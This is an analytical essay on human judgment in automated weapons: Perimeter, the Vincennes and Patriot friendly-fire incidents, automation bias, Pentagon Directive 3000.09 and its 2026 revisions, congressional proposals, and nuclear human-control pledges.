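On 31 July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president of Russia and the deputy chairman of its Security Council, reminded Donald Trump of the Dead Hand during a public quarrel about the war in Ukraine. His remark was a threat and revealed nothing about how Perimeter works. The next day Trump ordered two nuclear submarines to "appropriate regions", according to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025). RFE/RL noted that he did not say whether the submarines were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered. On 4 August the Kremlin played the matter down and urged restraint in nuclear rhetoric, according to Shelton's *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row* (2025).

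The system returned to the news in September 2026. Procurement records showed that between 2018 and 2024 the Russian military had sent enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable to a command bunker in the Urals known as Object 1335. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) concluded from these records that the system was active again.

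Podvig accepted that there had been a major upgrade but objected to the word "reactivated" because Russia had never switched the system off. Alexander Kazakov, a member of Russia's Council on Foreign and Defence Policy, also said that the system ran around the clock and always had, according to Белкин's *Эксперт Казаков* (2026). The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, had confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was on combat duty, according to *Удар возмездия* (2026) in the parliamentary newspaper Парламентская газета.

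The Russian press gave conflicting accounts of the human role. The parliamentary newspaper repeated Yarynich's version, in which authority passes to people in the bunker. The news site Lenta.ru's *В России высказались о модернизации советской системы ответного ядерного удара* (2026) did not mention them. It said that sensors detect a burst of gamma radiation, and a command rocket sends the launch signal if no order arrives within 20 minutes. It also quoted Stanislav Krapivnik, a former American army officer, who said that no one could persuade or deceive a system with thousands of sensors. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 are good reason to doubt his claim about deception. If he is right that no one could persuade the system, then no one could step in to correct the system's mistakes.

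Viktor Khalin, a retired general who had helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to help modernise it, made a better-informed statement. He wrote that Russia could now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of the Russian government, considers the difference enormous, because in the automated mode an officer can still hesitate and check the evidence. Podvig replies that the automatic mode was already possible in the 1980s and that the change matters little in a reserve bunker. If an officer's job is to turn a key when a red light comes on, a wire from the light to the key would do much the same thing.

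Only a person can refuse to launch, as Khodorkovsky points out. An officer might refuse even if every signal was genuine, because retaliation can no longer save anyone once deterrence has failed. But Podvig is right that an officer whose communication links have failed has little left to check. Podvig worries more about automation at an earlier stage, when staff assess warning data and Russian leaders decide whether to send the preliminary command. People at that stage may still be able to consult other sensors and call colleagues.

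## Human overrides in automated air defence, 1988 and 2003

Nobody has had to decide in a real war whether to launch through Perimeter, but air-defence crews have faced similar decisions in combat, with minutes or seconds to judge what a computer was showing them. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after the crew reported the opposite of the correct data in the ship's computers. In March and April 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people, after their crews believed incorrect information from their computers.

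### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system whose radar and computers track many aircraft at once and guide the ship's missiles. A human still decided to fire that day, and Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key himself. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas airport, which Iran's air force also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

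Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the US Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared tapes from the ship's computers with the crew's testimony.

| Time (GMT) | Recorded distance and altitude | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles, just after take-off | Labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
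| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Reported a military code linked to F-14s |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles; one officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers held fire and the warnings continued |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Began reporting that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Fired two missiles, which hit at 13,500 feet |

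The F-14 report probably came from a setting on one console. Aircraft carry "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which answers radio queries with a code. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but his equipment kept querying the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds, until he moved the setting by hand. A military aircraft on the ground may have answered, with unusual atmospheric conditions carrying its signal to the ship. The main computers recorded only a civilian code from the airliner.

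The altitude reports are harder to explain. The crew member who gave most of them eventually shouted that the aircraft was descending, while his own display showed it climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a situation unconsciously makes new evidence fit it. Fogarty also allowed that the man may have read out the distance, which really was falling, and that his listeners may have taken it for altitude.

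Several people could have caught the error. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude, but a small readout on each console did. The officer advising him on air threats did not look at his and later said of his colleagues, "I had no reason to doubt them." Rogers was watching the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell to the floor. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the airline schedule but did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the time zones were confusing. The admiral in Bahrain who agreed to the shot had no live data from the ship, so his approval was not an independent check.

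Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted it, because the aircraft was still unidentified, heading for the ship and ignoring warnings. Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. But the inquiry called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent, and found that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his computers.

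Commander David Carlson, whose frigate Sides was about 18 miles away, blamed Captain Rogers's attitude more than stress. He recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* that other officers had nicknamed the Vincennes "Robo Cruiser" and that restraint was "not her long suit". Carlson had judged the same aircraft harmless, partly because it was emitting no radar signals. His situation was easier because he was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading for his ship. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* reports that Carlson's specialists recognised the civilian code only at about the moment the Vincennes fired. Rogers had also let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point without firing, which counts against the idea that he was simply eager to shoot.

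The mistaken belief that the airliner had been diving persisted after the engagement. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe at first told the public the plane had been diving at an altitude of between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. The crew remembered 7,800 feet. According to the tapes, the airliner was at that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea.

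### Two Patriot mistakes

The Patriot is an Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, which Pentagon policy now calls operator-supervised, it fires unless an operator stops it.

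On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the software's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The battery queried the aircraft but got no answer because the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed, probably through a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show.

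The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider air picture. They had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

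Commanders then tried to add a human check before firing by keeping batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, near Karbala in Iraq, one battery reported an incoming missile and its command centre agreed. Seconds later a second battery detected the same object and concluded that it was under attack. The reports reinforced one another, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). But both batteries were using the same kind of equipment. NORAD's officers had recognised the false alarm of 1979 because readings from different kinds of sensors did not match the display.

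By Hawley's account, the officer in charge at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare for a decision, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptors destroyed a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. If Hawley is right, the safeguard failed because making a launcher ready was enough to make it fire.

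Accounts of this incident conflict. The Washington Post reported that the command centre had ordered the launch. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a local television report based partly on unnamed Army sources, supports Hawley's version. Hawley also believes that radar interference made a nonexistent missile appear on radar, and that the interceptor's own seeker then found the jet. Central Command said operators had mistaken the jet for a missile. None of the battalion's data recorders were working, so investigators could not establish the exact sequence of events or how many seconds were available.

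Operators could call up a target's speed, which would distinguish an aircraft from a missile, but the interceptors launched before anyone near Karbala had checked it. Riggs also describes two cases in which crews held fire. A battery about 100 miles to the south had more time when White's flight leader appeared as a missile. Its officers examined the data and did not fire, despite an order to do so. The next day, the display at the battery near Karbala showed fifteen missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its command centre and had authority to shoot. Its equipment was the same as the day before, but its officers held fire because they now had strong reason to distrust the display.

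### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, identified three main shortfalls. The military's encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but this war had nine missile engagements and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

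The third problem is that the same software can deserve an operator's trust in one war and not in another, depending on how many missiles the enemy fires. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or only about one in 20,000. But they engaged just nine real missiles, so two of their eleven targets, or 18 per cent, were friendly. If they had engaged 900 Iraqi missiles with the same error rate per flight, the share would have been two in 902, or about 0.2 per cent.

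Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough by themselves to cause the loss of the Tornado. That seems too strong, since a working IFF reply would have prevented the engagement. But automation did leave the Patriot crew little time to notice that the other safeguards had failed.

### Why people make poor monitors

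Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), it can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. In one experiment, accurate AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses modestly, while biased advice reduced their accuracy by about three times as much. Even when the biased advice came with explanations, the doctors were about nine percentage points less accurate than they were without the software. In a separate experiment, trainee doctors' accuracy in reading heart recordings fell from 57 to 48 per cent when they used a manipulated tool.

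Soldiers may not react as doctors do. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, point to research on the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people become more cautious about trusting software as the stakes rise. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, studied both tendencies in future officers. They cite the American military's use of AI to support decisions in the war against Iran as an example of the spread of such software. Their experiment, conducted earlier, in May 2025, compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Cadets are a better guide to military behaviour than civilians are, but such an experiment cannot reproduce months of watching a screen on which nothing happens.

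Major General Michael Vane, the Army's air-defence commander at Fort Bliss, was worried about this kind of work when he asked for help after the 2003 losses. He described an operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people cannot stay highly alert through long quiet periods. They also lose skill when a machine does the work, so they are slower to notice a fault and take over. Simulators help only partly, because it is hard to rehearse the extreme situations in which a human most needs to step in.

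Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriots had fired at Iraqi missiles in automatic mode, the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. Much of his evidence is personal observation and other people's research, but he had described the dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992. He says one of the Army's investigators later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003 in that paper.

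### Opposite errors and opposite remedies

Automation bias explains the Patriot losses better than it explains the Vincennes, where the crew trusted one another over the computer. A general instruction to trust the computer would have helped Rogers, who gave its data too little weight, but harmed the Patriot crews, who gave it too much. An instruction to distrust it would have had the opposite effect. Hawley argues that crews must learn from experience when a particular system is reliable, but armies rarely allow enough time for this.

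Better design would have made both errors easier to catch. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces such accidents to the gap between the people who use military software and those who write it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service. The missing altitude display on the Vincennes and the Patriot's all-or-nothing automatic mode support that view. Training and doctrine also matter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and found that the same technology can make automation bias more or less likely, depending on how an organization uses it.

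The case for keeping automatic fire is strong. In 2003 the Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Hawley himself supports a high level of automation against a large salvo, because operators who insisted on approving each shot could not keep up. Waiting can also be dangerous at sea. The year before the Vincennes fired, an Iraqi aircraft had attacked the USS Stark by mistake, and the Navy had since told its captains that they did not have to be shot at before responding.

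After Patriots shot down a second friendly aircraft, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that the Patriots needed to stop.

### What changed afterwards

After the Vincennes inquiry, the secretary of defense sent its recommendations to the Navy for action, but this does not prove that the Navy carried them all out. The changes after 2003 are better documented.

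- Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large Aegis screens, and to study an IFF setting that would follow a selected aircraft automatically.
- He also recommended training crews among simulated airliners and wording radio warnings so that pilots could tell which aircraft a ship meant. Crist rejected the new wording because he thought his command's revised warning was adequate.
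- British commanders called for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was implementing the recommendations.
- The Army added oversight to the Patriot's chain of command, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications.
- The Air Force kept its authority over Patriot shots, and still held it in 2017.

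The Defense Science Board had asked for more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and it still moved crews to other jobs before they became fully proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, operators kept making mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script.

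## American rules on autonomy in weapons, 2012–2026

In November 2012, nine years after Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, a policy on weapons that can choose their own targets. Officials revised it in January 2023, and President Trump ordered another revision in June 2026. The directive does not require a human to approve every attack, though many people believe it does, and it does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

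The 2023 revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24, adding a flow chart, a list of ethical principles and a working group to advise on reviews, but Breaking Defense reported no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the update, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which FAS published at the time, referred to a "human operator". The new one refers only to an "operator", but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

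### Three classes of weapon

The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), distinguishes weapons by who selects the target.

| Class | Who selects the target | What the operator can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A person | Choose an individual target or a "specific target group" | A homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable | A Patriot battery in automatic mode |
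| Other autonomous | The weapon | Decide when and where to activate it | Israel's Harpy drone, which hunts for radars |

The Harpy has been able to find and destroy radars since the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that the Harpy met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, so weapons of the third class existed before the policy.

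### Human judgment without a human in the loop

Designers of all three classes of weapon must let commanders and crews exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not define "appropriate." In 2016 American diplomats at the United Nations explained that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. A commander may meet the standard by studying an area, setting a time limit and switching on a weapon that then finds its own targets.

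Directive 3000.09 does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", which usually means that a person must approve each engagement. The Pentagon has encouraged the belief that the directive requires such approval. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an official's claim that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This may describe current practice, but the directive does not require it. The claim is true of the directive only if being in the loop includes switching the weapon on, and by that definition a human was also in the loop when the Patriots fired in 2003.

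The main control is a review by senior officials. The undersecretary for policy, the undersecretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The officials review it again before the forces receive it, with the undersecretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. In the first review, they check the design and the plans for testing it. In the second, they need evidence that people can exercise judgment with the finished weapon, that trained operators can understand its displays and that it performs under realistic conditions. Lawyers review the weapon both times. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

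Four kinds of weapon do not need this approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases with people on them, or crewed ships and vehicles, by engaging equipment such as missiles in a sudden or massed attack
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles in a similar way
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment

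The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

The exemption for defending bases and ships appears to cover the Patriot and Aegis, the systems whose crews made the mistakes of 2003 and 1988. Hawley accepts that no crew could approve every shot against a large salvo, which is probably the reason for the exemption. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's rules on testing, training and displays.

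Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is or whether reviewers have rejected any weapons. Officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that they were still "largely unforthcoming" three years later.

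### Testing, and who can stop an attack

Testers must try each weapon against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, look for unexpected behaviour and repeat tests after software changes. They must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct a fault found in service. The directive aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" and explicitly rejects never firing as a way to minimise the risk.

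Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets no acceptable error rate for autonomous weapons. Choosing one would be hard because the rate depends on whether errors are counted per flight or per engagement. In 2003, the Patriot's error rate was tiny per friendly flight but high per engagement.

The rules do not seem to require that a person be able to stop every attack. Every weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must either end the engagement, which requires no human involvement, or get further instructions from an operator. Operators must have clear procedures for turning functions off, and the Pentagon's ethical principles call for the ability to deactivate an AI system that behaves in unintended ways. But only the operator-supervised class is defined by a person's ability to end an engagement before the damage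 becomes unacceptable. A drone that flies beyond radio range could presumably comply by ending its attack after a set time, even though nobody could call it back.

### A swarm and a scattered tank formation

Just Security gives an example that tests the definitions. A reconnaissance aircraft finds a formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade sends a swarm of drones to destroy it. The drones arrive 20 minutes later, after the tanks have scattered to find cover.

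At launch, the attack fits the semi-autonomous class because a person chose the targets, and the directive gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group. After the tanks scatter, the classification depends on how the software finds them. A tank that can drive at 30 kilometres an hour may, after 20 minutes, be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its last known position. That is an area of about 314 square kilometres, which may also contain other tanks.

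If another aircraft has tracked every tank since the officer chose the formation, the drones are attacking the same vehicles and the weapon is still semi-autonomous. If nobody tracked the tanks, and the drones attack any tank of the right model within the circle, the directive excludes the weapon from the semi-autonomous class, because a model of tank is a general type and not a specific group. The swarm is then selecting its own targets, so its developers should have obtained senior approval.

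In an intermediate case, the software might use a tank's position, heading and markings to estimate the probability that it came from the original formation. Suppose the software attacks ten tanks, each with an estimated probability of 90 per cent. If those estimates are accurate and independent, the chance that all ten came from the formation is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and on average one of the ten did not. The directive does not set a minimum probability for an attack.

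The nearest guidance concerns homing missiles that find their target after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that "maximize the probability" that only the chosen targets are in view when the missile's sensor switches on. This standard works for a missile whose sensor covers a small patch of sea, but it is much less helpful for drones that search hundreds of square kilometres.

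The rule on time and area is a partial solution. The commander could limit the search to, say, two kilometres and five minutes, after which the drones would have to ask for instructions or, if the enemy was jamming their radios, stop searching. This would reduce the number of wrong tanks they could find, but it would not settle whether the commander had chosen the tank they did find. Just Security adds that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm broke the laws of war.

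The classification determines who examines the weapon. If the developer and the service treat the swarm as semi-autonomous, they must document that decision but don't need approval from the three senior officials.

A weapon's class also depends on how the military uses it. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must approve each attack. The same drone could therefore belong to either class. In Libya, forces reportedly used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone to attack retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Its manufacturer disputes that the drone acted autonomously and says a person is meant to carry out such strikes. The American directive partly covers this problem, since commanders may not use or modify a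 weapon in ways that would require senior approval unless they get that approval. However, they could still change how much a drone does by itself far more quickly than officials could review the change.

### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) inferred from this that the Pentagon would reconsider its earlier restraints.

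Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, rejected changes to its contract that would have removed two safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, and a legal battle followed.

The Pentagon's directive allows fully autonomous weapons if the right officials approve them, so Anthropic was asking for a stricter limit than the military had set for itself. The Pentagon's objection was reasonable, since a company is not answerable to voters for how the country fights, and commanders need to know that a supplier will not withdraw a tool in the middle of a war. But the limit in the contract did not depend on a secret review or on how officials read the word "appropriate". It was still a fragile safeguard, because the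 Pentagon could buy a model from a company that asked for no such limit.

### NSPM-11 and the missing directive

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It directed the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and keep commanders accountable for its use. It also rescinded President Biden's AI memorandum and the associated guidance, which included a nuclear safeguard.

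Two provisions relate to the dispute with Anthropic. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that the military depends on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The second rule is "largely considered a response" to the legal battle, according to CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

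AI systems must also be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to watch how a system works and what results it produces, and to take "corrective action as needed". This standard is looser than the directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon, because it does not specify who must act or how soon. Engineers who studied a mistaken attack and corrected the software the following week would arguably have met it, even though their correction came too late to override that attack.

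NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. As of early December, the Pentagon appears not to have publicly announced a new directive or explained a delay. It may have finished the update without publishing it. Some of the new rules may also be secret, because the memorandum called for a classified annex within the same 90 days. The 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can examine, and how the update will treat human judgment is unknown.

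Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had objected to the short deadline in a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, which asked for answers by 26 June (Gallego 2026). He worried that a hurried revision would weaken testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, which could cost the United States its bases in allied countries. He also worried that an enemy who understood this might trick a hastily tested weapon into causing such an incident. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accused the administration of paying only "lip service" to civil liberties.

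### The Senate's list and the House's instruction

The next administration can replace a memorandum or directive, and a waiver can set aside the review even sooner. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting much of the policy into law. It approved the text as part of the annual defence bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026).

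The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but listed what an operator must have. Liang describes the main requirements:

- human supervision of the weapon
- a way to intervene or end its operation
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target

The text would also make the existing senior review a legal requirement and create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such records would have been useful in 2003, when none of the Patriot battalion's data recorders were working. They might make it harder to blame an accident on one bad component, a habit that Sagan criticised after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Another provision, from Democrat Mark Kelly and Republican Tom Cotton, would require the Pentagon to study whether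 troops lose essential skills when they rely on AI.

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. Its Republican majority accepted language that came largely from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and partly from Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). A separate clause would forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

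These requirements would help an operator understand a weapon and stop it. They would do less to give the operator enough time to do so. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. Enforcement is also doubtful. The committee wants the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, but the administration has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

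The House version instructs the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves the details to officials. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

The Senate has moved more slowly. On 14 July a vote to begin debate on its bill, S. 4784, failed despite a 50–46 majority in favour (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the committee's draft. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary *Defense, 2027*, apparently from November, cites the defence bill by its Senate number rather than as a law. No clear public evidence shows that Congress had agreed on a final text by early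 December, so the Senate framework remains a proposal.

### A command for autonomous warfare

While Congress debated the rules, the Pentagon began building an organisation to field the weapons faster. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September at the Marine Corps base in Quantico (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

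The Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, leads the team setting it up. On 30 November, he and his deputy issued a memo setting out the timetable. Vincent (2026) obtained the memo and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should be able to begin work by 1 October 2027.

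A new combatant command requires legislation. The Senate committee's bill would create a similar command, responsible for training, doctrine and supplying forces to other commands. But according to West's memo, if Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate the authority he already has.

The approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed forces and to win the "cost exchange" by destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones. The published mission statement does not mention human judgment, but this proves little because the directive would still apply to the command. The command's training and doctrine could shape what "appropriate" means in practice more than any definition would, much as the Army's choices about Patriot crews and training did before 2003. A single headquarters could teach every service the lessons of an accident, but it could also spread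 bad habits among them.

### The argument over flexible wording

The directive's flexible wording allows it to cover very different weapons. A ship facing twenty missiles may have to fire automatically, so requiring a person to approve every shot would be dangerous. But merely requiring a person to switch the weapon on would be far too weak for a planned raid on a warehouse, when an officer may have hours to check the target.

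Technology also changes faster than regulation. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy on AI could be outdated within six months, and that the United States had to be able to respond to what its adversaries introduced. Horowitz said officials had written the 2023 directive so that it could adapt to new technology, and he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. He still thought it would be useful for Congress to put the central role of human judgment into law.

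The wording gives an outsider almost no way to show that anyone has broken the rule. A military service can decide what level of judgment is appropriate, build a weapon that allows it and submit the weapon to a review whose results stay secret. The standard also concerns what a design allows people to do, so a display with a cancel button can meet it even if the operator has four seconds to press the button and has never practised.

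The Senate committee's approach seems better because it fixes the minimum that every operator must have and lets the amount of judgment vary with the situation. It could go further and require tests of whether ordinary crews, under realistic pressure, notice errors and stop the weapon in time. The directive already calls for demonstrations before fielding, so the missing step is a published measure of success. The Pentagon could publish only the test method and the required result without showing an enemy how to defeat a weapon.

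### Does the policy reach software that writes the plan?

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It would probably not cover a program that analyzes intelligence, proposes targets and assigns missiles to them, unless officials treated the program as part of a weapon. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's definitions also do not clearly cover the software agents used in "agentic warfare". The company Scale AI uses that term for agents that plan and carry out several steps and offer commanders courses of action.

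Suppose software compiles a list of forty targets, an officer approves the whole list in five minutes, and each missile flies to its assigned target. The missiles are semi-autonomous and need no senior review, because formally a person selected every target. But the officer has an average of seven and a half seconds to consider each one. If the software has listed a school as a barracks, the missile assigned to it will hit the school without malfunctioning.

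CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and times attacks as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring planning tools under the directive's rules on testing and human judgment. But deciding where the chain begins would be hard. A program that translates intercepted messages may influence which building a missile hits, and sending every such program to three senior officials would overwhelm the review. A narrower rule could cover only software that names targets or recommends attacking them.

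Lawmakers have begun to address the gap. Gallego asked in his letter how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire caused by software recommendations as well as by weapons. The Senate committee's bill goes further and would forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the standard to planning, when officers still have time to ask for a different plan. But as NOTUS points out, the bill does not spell out what that judgment would involve, so the officer with five minutes to review forty targets might still comply with it.

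## Commitments to keep humans in nuclear launch decisions, 2022–2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. All five have now said publicly that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, but their promises differ. Some cover only the decision to launch, not the software that can shape almost everything a leader sees before deciding.

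### Six statements compared

Kimball (2026) collected most of the official wordings in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. He heads the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington.

| Date | Who | Key words | What humans must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain and France | "will maintain human control and involvement" | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons |
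| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "affirmed the need to maintain human control" | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | US Congress | "requiring positive human actions" | Carrying out the president's decision |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | "demands" human control and oversight | Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems as a whole |
| May 2026 | Russia | human judgment plays "a decisive role" | "the field of nuclear weapons" |
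| 2026 | United States | "retain" a human in the loop "in all cases" | Informing and carrying out the president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons |

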